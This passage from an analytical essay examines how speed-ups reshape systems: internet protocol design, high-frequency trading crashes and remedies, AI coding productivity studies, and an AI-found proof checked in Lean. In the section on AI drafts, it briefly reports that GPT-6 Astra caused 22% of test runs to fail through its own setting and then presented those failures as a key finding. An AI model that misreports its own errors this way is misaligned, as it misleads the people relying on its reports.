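Designers can create this kind of insulation on purpose. David Parnas argued in 1972 that each part of a program should hide a decision that is likely to change, a principle known as information hiding. He compared two designs for a program that makes an index. In one, the parts followed the steps of the work and nearly all of them depended on how the program stored its text, so changing the storage meant rewriting most of the program. In the other, only one part depended on how the text was stored, and the rest called that part to get what they needed. SQL likewise hides how a whole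 database stores its data from the programs that use it.

The end-to-end argument of Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark (1984) concerns what to leave out of a lower layer. When a file is copied between two computers, a disk or a program at either end may damage it even if the network never loses a byte. The ends therefore have to check the file however reliable the network is, although some reliability inside the network may save time. This reasoning kept IP simple and allowed the repairs to TCP to be made at the two ends.

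These arguments explain why an interface can last, but not why the internet ended up with one dominant protocol in the middle. Saamer Akhshabi and Constantine Dovrolis modelled how this could happen in 2011. The internet's protocols form an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many kinds of link at the bottom and very few protocols at the waist, where IP sits. In their model, a protocol gets its value from the protocols above that use it, and it competes with others in its layer that serve many of the same protocols. New protocols keep appearing, and protocols with much less value than a competitor tend to disappear.

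Near the bottom, each protocol can serve almost everything above it, so competitors have similar values and many survive. Near the top, protocols serve different purposes and seldom compete. In between, they overlap enough to compete but differ widely in value, so a few drive out the rest. Newcomers then face rivals that already have many users. The model does not include link speed, and it produces an hourglass from many starting points. Other mechanisms could produce the same shape, so the resemblance to the internet is only modest evidence for the model.

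### Good fit or costly exit

An interface can last because it suits its purpose or because replacing it costs too much. *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around* (Stonebraker and Pavlo, 2024) gives IMS, an IBM database from the 1960s, as an example of one that survives only because of cost. Many companies still run it because moving their data would be expensive and risky, but no start-up would choose it for a new application. This suggests that we can tell the two reasons apart by looking at what people choose when they have no old system to protect.

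SQL does well on this test. In the 2000s, developers of the "NoSQL" databases rejected it as too slow for large websites, and their users wrote instructions for fetching records one at a time. By the end of the 2010s, almost all of these systems had added a language like SQL, and MongoDB, the last major system without one, added one for its cloud service in 2021. SQL had also gained features from its rivals, including a way to store the nested records that NoSQL systems used. Promoters of vector databases, which find items that are similar in meaning, have since argued against SQL again, but Pavlo (2026), in a talk also called *What Goes Around Comes Around... and Around*, still considers it the preferred default.

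The test is imperfect because even a start-up has to hire programmers, most of whom already know SQL. Gatterbauer's slides quote researchers who call the way SQL combines operations "terrible". The idea of describing a result and letting the database engine choose the method probably lasts because it works well, but SQL's syntax may last mainly because so many people have learned it.

For a network protocol, the cost of leaving depends on how many others have left. Suppose that people can use only one of two protocols, that each is useful in proportion to the share of people it reaches, and that the new one is q times as good. If a share f has already moved, moving pays only when qf > 1 − f, which means

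f > 1/(1 + q)

A protocol twice as good as the existing one needs a third of all users before anyone else gains by switching, and one that is ten times as good needs 9%. The extensions to TCP avoided this problem because computers fall back on the old rules whenever the other end does not support the new ones. IPv6 did not, because a computer with only a new address cannot exchange packets directly with one that has only an old address. Networks have had to run both versions side by side, and more than 25 years after the IETF published IPv6, only about half of Google's users reach Google over IPv6. The old address format has thus lasted largely because it is hard to replace. But the designers of IPv6 could have changed the service as well as the addresses, and they kept the simple delivery of packets without guarantees.

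## Computer trading

Stock exchanges also kept an old interface, the order book, while the machinery around it became much faster. The book lists offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and the exchange matches each incoming order against it, usually first come, first served. In the 1990s, exchanges began to replace their trading floors with matching engines, computers that pair buyers with sellers, which let firms automate their own side too. In high-frequency trading, firms use computers to place and cancel orders within small fractions of a second, and they often hold the shares only briefly.

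### From seconds to microseconds

Sandberg writes that trading delays fell from whole seconds at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010. On the New York Stock Exchange, the average time to execute a small order that could trade at once fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) report in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* that the Singapore Exchange soon advertised a response time of under 90 microseconds (millionths of a second). They also mention a $300 million transatlantic cable designed to save 5 milliseconds.

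Another cable opened in 2010 and cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links, which take a straighter path through air, later cut it to about 8.5. Light needs 7.9 milliseconds to cover the distance both ways, so the time can't fall much further.

Firms pay for such links because assets with related prices trade in different places. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares, trades in Chicago. SPY, a fund that holds the same shares, trades mainly in data centres in New Jersey. When the E-mini's price rises, a fast trader takes the following steps.

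1. A computer next to the Chicago exchange reads the new price and calculates that SPY is now worth more than sellers in New Jersey are asking.
2. It sends the news east by microwave, which takes about four milliseconds.
3. A second computer, in New Jersey, buys SPY at the old price, while the first sells E-minis in Chicago to lock in the difference.
4. The sellers' computers receive the same news and try to cancel their offers. The matching engine handles one message at a time, so whichever arrives first succeeds.

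The seller is often a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and earns the gap between its two prices, called the spread. Economists call the fast trader's profit "latency arbitrage".

### Crashes too fast for people

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) made the best-known claim that speed changed markets in kind. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction before turning back. They found 18,520 such moves, or about twelve per trading day. Moves lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

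The sizes of the slower events followed a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. Larger price movements over longer periods follow one too. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included events shorter than about 950 milliseconds for upward spikes and 650 milliseconds for crashes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that people influence prices over timescales longer than these, while machines alone set prices over shorter ones. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), described the result as a new behavioural regime. The match with chess is suggestive at best, because the researchers had to explain the longer figure for spikes after finding it, by supposing that most traders own shares and so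 react faster to a fall.

Their explanation was crowding. In their model, N traders choose strategies by looking at the last m price movements, which allows 2^(m+1) different strategies. Everything depends on the ratio

η = 2^(m+1)/N

If η is above 1, few traders share a strategy and their orders largely cancel out, so price swings grow roughly as √N. If η is below 1, many traders use the same strategy and act together, so swings grow in proportion to N. Johnson and colleagues assumed that the fastest programs have to be simple because they have so little time, which makes m small and the programs more alike. Speed causes crashes in the model only through this similarity. With 100 traders, the typical swing in the model's units is 9.5 when m is 9, and at least 20 when m is 2. With 400 traders, these figures become 16 and 81.

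Golub and colleagues blamed regulation instead. American rules forbid an exchange to trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but they protect only the best price on each exchange, not the offers behind it. Traders can bypass the search for better prices by using an intermarket sweep order, which takes the protected offers on every exchange and then trades through the remaining offers on a single exchange at progressively worse prices.

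Suppose that exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50.00. Below that price, A has buyers for 100 shares at every five-cent step, and B has buyers for 1,000 shares at $49.99. A trader who sells 100 shares on B and 1,100 on A pushes A's price down ten steps to $49.50, a fall of 1%, although B had buyers for 1,000 of those 1,100 shares at one cent below the starting price.

Golub and colleagues found 5,140 events in four volatile months between 2008 and 2010, and traced 68% of them to sweep orders. In one, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and recovered immediately. The last 57 of the 58 trades in the fall were marked as sweep orders. Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because spikes were as common as crashes, but that excludes only rules that treat falls differently from rises, and buyers can use sweep orders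 just as sellers can.

A single large order also explains many of the mini flash crashes that Braun, Fiegen and colleagues studied in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018). They found 5,529 crashes in S&P 500 companies during 2007 and 2008, and in about 60% of them one order moved the price by at least 0.5%. A person could have placed that order. However, their data recorded times only to the second, so they had to guess how trades were spaced within each second.

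In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) repeated the analysis with much finer timing on 100 heavily traded stocks. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 492 of the 2021 events fell on 28 January, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. Spreads widened before the events began, and the largest jumps came with little trading. Henrichs and colleagues therefore attributed most events to brief shortages of offers, which can arise when traders of any sort cancel orders.

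Their counts also suggest that faster trading did not steadily produce more crashes. They found 5.9 events per stock in 2014, using the same two-second limit as Braun and colleagues, compared with 5.8 per stock per year in 2007 and 2008. The comparison is rough because the stocks differed and the earlier period included a financial crisis. It does not rule out an earlier transition, but if shorter timescales brought ever more crowding, we would expect a rise.

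These events are over before anyone can intervene, whatever starts them, and that is a change in kind for market supervisors. The evidence that crowds of similar machines cause them is much weaker. *How Complexity and Uncertainty Grew with Algorithmic Trading* (2020), a study of currency trading, found that trading became more predictable, more complex and more uncertain as algorithms spread. Earlier movements explained more about what came next, but the part they could not explain also grew.

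### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Most of those events affected one stock for under a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next fifteen. The American regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) released their full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

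The regulators' account begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. At that rate, about 833,000 contracts had to trade in total for the fund to complete its sale. Fast traders bought many of the fund's contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold more. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company, which took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours.

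In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28, fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Very few other buyers were left. The exchange's software then detected that further trades would move the price too far and stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

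Individual shares kept falling for several minutes because the pause applied only to futures. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before. The fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, so a sudden change in their behaviour is unlikely to have caused the crash. Their ordinary behaviour could still have made it worse. They normally held few contracts and resold them quickly, so they could smooth out small imbalances between buyers and sellers but not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts.

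Nanex, the data company that first identified the smaller crashes, disputed the importance of the fund's sale. It concluded that the program waited for buyers to accept its asking price and made most of its sales after the market reached its lowest point. Nanex blamed a flood of quotes and delays in the price feeds, which would have left some traders acting on old prices. The fund had sold fewer than half of its contracts when the recovery began, according to the regulators' own figures, which partly supports Nanex's account of the timing.

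The five-second pause interrupted a loop in which each program reacted to the others' trades, though it was too short for people to work out what was happening. A program that responds in 10 milliseconds could have gone round that loop 500 times in five seconds, while buyers with slower systems were still deciding whether to return. The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause helped, but the market might have turned at about that time anyway.

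### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A fault inside a single firm can also develop faster than the people responsible can respond. In summer 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, installed new trading software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old program, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting switched on the old program, which began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through.

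According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old program on those as well.

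Forty-five minutes is not an unusually long time to find an unfamiliar software fault. A broker making the same mistake by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have placed 270 orders in that time. Faster trading made each minute of the search cost Knight far more, though it did not make the search itself longer.

### A faster race for the same profit

In ordinary trading, extra speed seems to have changed much less. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) studies price gaps between the E-mini and SPY. The two prices move almost exactly together over a minute, but their movements are nearly unrelated over a millisecond, because one market has not yet reacted to the other. Traders closed these gaps about 14 times faster in 2011 than in 2005, as the median duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from a typical gap stayed about the same.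 The number of gaps depended on how much the market was moving, not on how fast the traders were.

A simplified version of their model explains why. Suppose that N equally fast firms compete, and that one of them acts as market maker, offering to sell a share at h above its current value and to buy at h below. Ordinary investors trade with it a times a minute, and it earns h from each. News moves the share's value by J, which is more than h, b times a minute. The market maker then tries to cancel its old offer while the other N − 1 firms try to trade against it. Each firm is equally likely to be first, so the market maker loses J − h in (N − 1)/N of the races. Its profit per minute is

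ah − b(J − h)(N − 1)/N

and each of the other firms makes b(J − h)/N. Firms will switch roles until both are equally profitable, which happens when

h = bJ/(a + b)

With nine ordinary trades a minute, one piece of news a minute and a jump of one cent, h is a tenth of a cent. The formula doesn't include the number of firms or their speed, so if every firm becomes ten times faster, investors still pay a tenth of a cent and the firms still compete for 0.9 cents per share each minute. But a firm that stays at the old speed loses every race, so each firm has a reason to pay for the next upgrade. The 2015 published version of *The high-frequency trading arms race* calls the result socially wasteful.

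Races are hard to count because ordinary market data omit the losers' failed orders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including failed orders. The data cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

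Each company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British shares, had about one race a minute, or about 51,000 races across the index in a trading day of eight and a half hours. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, in which light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

An average race was worth only half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which the price can change). Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races cost investors about 0.005% of the value they trade, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. They put the total at about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, and calculated that removing the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the count of races.

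*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises the case made by defenders of fast trading, who say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. Sandberg also credits automated trading with better liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and more informative prices. This is consistent with the findings about races, because replacing a person who takes ten seconds with a computer brings savings besides speed, and someone who holds shares for ten years gains almost nothing when two prices agree after 7 milliseconds instead of 97.

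The race can also make decisions worse. In 2013, the Israeli military posted a message on Twitter marking forty years since the Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped as programs apparently took it for news of fighting. Rivals could have traded on the message in less time than it took to check it. Sandberg points out that even a trader who knows the truth can lose money by acting on it alone once others have moved the price.

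### Halts, delays and auctions

Regulators and exchanges have mostly responded by pausing trading. Two weeks after the flash crash, the SEC told Congress of a plan for circuit breakers, which pause trading in any stock whose price moves too far. The first version stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. It took effect only after the bad trades had happened. In 2013, exchanges began to replace it with price bands, which block trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes. For most large stocks, the limit is 5% during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading pauses.

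Price bands prevent trades at a penny, but they can make it harder for traders to correct wrong prices. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not work out that value while trading in those shares kept stopping.

China's experience in January 2016 was worse. A new rule stopped the whole market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5%, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. On 7 January, the market reached the first limit within a quarter of an hour, reopened, and fell to the second almost at once. The regulator suspended the rule that night, four days after it took effect. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it happens, so the rule may have made the market fall faster.

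How long trading should pause depends on what caused the fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee on the flash crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. Five seconds is enough to interrupt a loop between programs, but investors may need hours to work out what a war or a bank failure means for prices.

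Deliberate delays are meant to limit the race for speed between traders, not to prevent crashes. IEX, an American exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre. The delay works because it gives the exchange time to update the price of certain waiting orders before a fast trader can reach them. If every message were delayed equally, the same ones would still arrive first.

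An exchange's choice of which messages to delay affects who benefits. In 2015, the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds for orders that traded immediately, but exempted some market makers' orders. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that market makers on Alpha gained, but that trading became more expensive across the whole Canadian market.

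Budish and colleagues proposed a larger change, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects sealed orders for a fixed interval, such as one second, and then matches them all at a single price. A trader who is 5 microseconds faster than a rival benefits only if news arrives in the last few microseconds of the interval. With a one-second interval, about one piece of news in 200,000 does. If several firms try to buy from a market maker whose offer is out of date, the highest bidder succeeds, so their competition pushes the price towards the correct one.

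In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues added that batching would put more orders in the book and so make mini flash crashes less likely. This is a prediction, though it would follow if Henrichs and colleagues are right about brief shortages of offers. The 17% saving in trading costs is also a prediction, calculated from a market that did not use auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Auctions also make investors wait, and an exchange that is alone in adopting them may lose business to exchanges that match orders immediately.

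Sandberg points out that a circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically, stops only the events its designers described in advance, and may create "a false sense of security" about everything else. It depends on a measurement that reaches a set limit whenever something is seriously wrong, and only then. If the limit is too easy to reach, trading stops for no reason. If the software measures the wrong quantity, a fault can continue, and a faster halt would not help.

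The size of Knight's own holdings would have been a much better quantity to monitor than stock prices. Its losses averaged about $3 million per stock, and a firm can lose that much without moving the price of a large company's shares by 10%. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but its software did not stop trading when the account exceeded it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so at a steady rate they would have passed $2 million in the first second.

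## AI-written code and proofs

At Knight Capital, computers placed orders much faster than staff could find out what was wrong. Software teams now face a milder form of this mismatch. A coding agent, an AI model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results, can draft in minutes a change that would take a programmer a day. A colleague usually still has to read the change before customers get it, and people read at about the same speed as before.

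### Where the time goes

After someone decides what a software change should do, a programmer or an agent writes it, a colleague reviews it, the team tests and releases it, and somebody maintains it for years. Good data on how much time each step takes are scarce. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the total. The rest goes to review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation.

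Suppose a change takes 40 hours of work, of which 12 hours (30%) go on writing and testing. If AI makes those two steps ten times faster, they take 1.2 hours and the whole change takes 29.2. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up is

1/(0.7 + 0.3/10) = 1.37

Instantaneous writing and testing would raise it only to 1.43. This is Brooks's argument about the limits of better tools, with current figures.

The calculation assumes that the other 28 hours stay the same, but writing code faster can lengthen them. If review takes four of those hours, the saving of 10.8 hours disappears once review grows to 14.8 hours, or 3.7 times as long. Review might take that long if there is far more code to read and nobody on the team wrote it.

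### Field evidence, 2025 to 2026

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

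Company records from the same year show more output and more work for reviewers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites figures on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which collects data on software teams. Teams that used AI heavily finished 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for review. The average pull request grew by 154%, review time rose by 91%, and bug counts rose by 9%. Pull requests were about two and a half times as large but took less than twice as long to review, which suggests that reviewers read each line less closely. Teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in other respects, so AI did not necessarily cause all of these differences.

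METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the original programmers and 4% less for the new ones, though both margins of error included a slowdown. These figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 (METR, 2026), and some programmers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

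In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The original trial was under way in March 2025, and programmers in it also thought AI was helping and were wrong. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

The Faros data had grown to cover 22,000 developers by the same month. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains.

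The most careful study of whole firms is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). It compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms were finishing larger pieces of work instead. Review took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

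Amdahl's law could account for much of this gap even if review had not become harder. If writing and testing take 30% of the time and become 1.3 times faster, output should rise by only about 7%, which is within the range consistent with Chen and Stratton's data. The longer reviews could reduce that gain further.

Review times can rise steeply even if the code is no worse than before. Suppose reviewers can handle μ changes a day, programmers submit λ a day, and both submissions and review times vary at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval is

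1/(μ − λ)

If a team can review ten changes a day and receives eight, a change waits half a day on average. If submissions rise by 23%, to 9.84 a day, the average wait rises to more than six days. If they rise by 25% or more, the queue grows without limit. In practice, reviewers would skim or get help from colleagues long before then, but a modest increase in code can still overwhelm a team that was already busy.

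Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) found a larger effect among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. With the autonomous agents, the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* adds that developers put more new apps into the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

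These figures also allow a rough check on the share of time that goes on writing code. If writing became 2.8 times faster and releases became 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law gives

p = (1 − 1/1.3)/(1 − 1/2.8) = 0.36

This is just above the range of 25–35%. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the amount of work in a commit varies and agents may save their changes more often than people do.

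Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks eventually. The obvious way is to have AI also review the code. That would work only if the AI could reliably recognise good code.

### Drafts that fall short

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested how much of its own work the best models could do. Its staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, covers six models, including two new ones. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the October round, the models did worse at tasks that called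 for judgment than at clearly defined ones such as coding, which is a bad sign for using them as reviewers.

Someone still has to find the faults in the AI's work, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI saves 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the report could easily have believed it.

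Whether such drafts save time depends mainly on the cost of checking them. Suppose a person needs m hours to do a task and c hours to check an AI draft, and that a fraction q of drafts are good enough. If the person has to start again whenever a draft fails, the average time with AI is c + (1 − q)m. This is less than m when

c < qm

If a task takes a person ten hours and checking an AI draft takes three, using AI saves time on average when more than 30% of drafts pass. The required share is lower if people can repair a bad draft instead of starting again. If drafting already takes only minutes, making it ten times faster would hardly affect whether AI saves time.

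If a machine can do the checking, c is close to zero for the person. AI can then save time even if only one draft in a thousand is right, because it can produce thousands and show people only one that passed. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, offers some evidence from a similar task. Participants had to make a program for training AI models run faster, so timing the program could show whether each change had helped. With Claude Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This compares two AI models, so it does not show how long people would take without AI.

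Tests also reduce the work of checking ordinary software, but only for the cases someone thought to test. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who was supervising a coding agent and found a physically invalid calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests.

### A proof on the third day

Machines can check more in mathematics than in any other field. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's system ran many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model and completed a proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted it. The system then improved the result twice.

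The conjecture is about how much of its input a computer must read. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. After T reads, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree d of at most 2T. A bit's influence is the squared change in this polynomial when the bit flips, averaged over all strings. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, if the polynomial's values have variance v, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however long the string is.

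If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one on most strings.

1. It finds the bit with the most influence and reads it.
2. It puts that bit's value into the polynomial, which leaves a polynomial in the remaining bits.
3. It repeats these steps until no remaining bit has much influence.
4. The polynomial is then nearly constant, and its value is close to the quantum computer's probability of answering yes.

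The number of reads grows only as a fixed power of T, so there is no exponential advantage.

### What Lean checks

To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. The check is the same regardless of the proof's length or author, and it fails if there is a single gap.

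Lean does not check whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted. For any polynomial on n bits, the influences add up to at least 4v, so some bit must have an influence of at least 4v/n. This takes only a few lines to prove, but the bound shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. If somebody left the words "however long the string is" out of the formal statement, Lean would accept the easy proof, even though the theorem would be no use to Aaronson and Ambainis. People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

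People took considerably longer to understand the AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture than the machine took to find it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) said he believed the result because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case in August, wrote a shorter explanation for other specialists. Aaronson did not yet understand the proof himself, although PSI had told him about it several weeks earlier.

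A certificate also doesn't prevent people from misreading the result. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already expected not to exist. The theorem doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers, for example, because that method relies on a repeating pattern rather than random input.

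### A conference changes its rules

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have had to deal with many AI-written papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. It worried about too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

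For its 2027 conference, STOC limited each author to five submissions and stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers. All submissions are public, partly so that reviewers can use AI on them without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use AI too, but they must disclose any substantial use, and only humans can be listed as authors.

STOC's most unusual rule is that each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video talk by an author who appears on screen. The *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, even if its technical content is strong. The rule puts a slow human step back into the authors' work, because somebody has to learn the paper well enough to explain it. It adds less work for reviewers, who don't have to watch the talks.

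The committee had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list showed 1,665. If each paper were assigned to one of the committee's 99 members, each member would have about 17 papers, compared with about eight if there were 800 submissions. The limit of five may have held the number down, but it did not restrict how many people could submit.

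Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR's submissions had already grown by two-thirds the year before, so AI-written papers are probably not the only cause. The organisers of FOCS, another leading theory conference, are surveying researchers about how to change its reviewing and format. The survey, *FOCS community survey* by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, closes in January 2027.

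### How far the work has changed

Research in theoretical computer science has changed in kind by all three parts of the test. The new task is the least obvious part, because Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years. Computers had also helped with proofs since the 1970s, though people designed those proofs. The new task is obtaining a proof that researchers have good reason to trust before anybody understands it. STOC's rules are clear evidence of reorganisation.

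Publications have also become a less reliable way for departments to predict how good a candidate's future research will be, because a long list is now weaker evidence of what the candidate can do. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) worries that departments may reward good prompts and access to expensive models. He passes on advice from a group of theory faculty that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, perhaps at a blackboard.

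But Fortnow also asks why it took AI to make the field put quality before quantity. Counting papers was a poor way to judge researchers even before AI, and Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers and funding agencies already judge candidates on a few selected papers. AI seems to have made an old weakness much more serious, as the railways did with local time.

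The evidence for software is more mixed. Programmers have reorganised their days, and some now run several agents at once and would turn down paid work rather than do half of it without AI. Commit counts have also become a poor guide to the number of releases. But Chen and Stratton found no significant change in firms' finished output. They also found no effect on total employment, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their data end in March 2026, and agents have improved since.

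Individual tasks can change sooner than whole firms. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. When the charts still needed correcting, a faster model would have saved Epoch's staff very little time.

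## AI research done with AI

When AI companies use AI to improve their own models, training is a slow step, as is checking results. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and the training takes just as long whether a person or an AI had the idea.

### Thinking and waiting

One cycle of research on, say, a better training method goes roughly as follows.

| Step | Thought or waiting |
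|---|---|
| Choose an idea and design an experiment | Thought |
| Write and debug the code | Thought, with short test runs |
| Get a turn on the company's processors | Waiting |
| Train one or more small models | Waiting |
| Analyse the results | Thought |
| Repeat promising experiments with larger models | Waiting |

AI has mostly sped up the thinking involved in AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes writing its code by hand until 2023, then copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 using agents that could write whole files. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team can now write scripts and debug failures in hours instead of days, but still needs processors, power and clean data to test its ideas.

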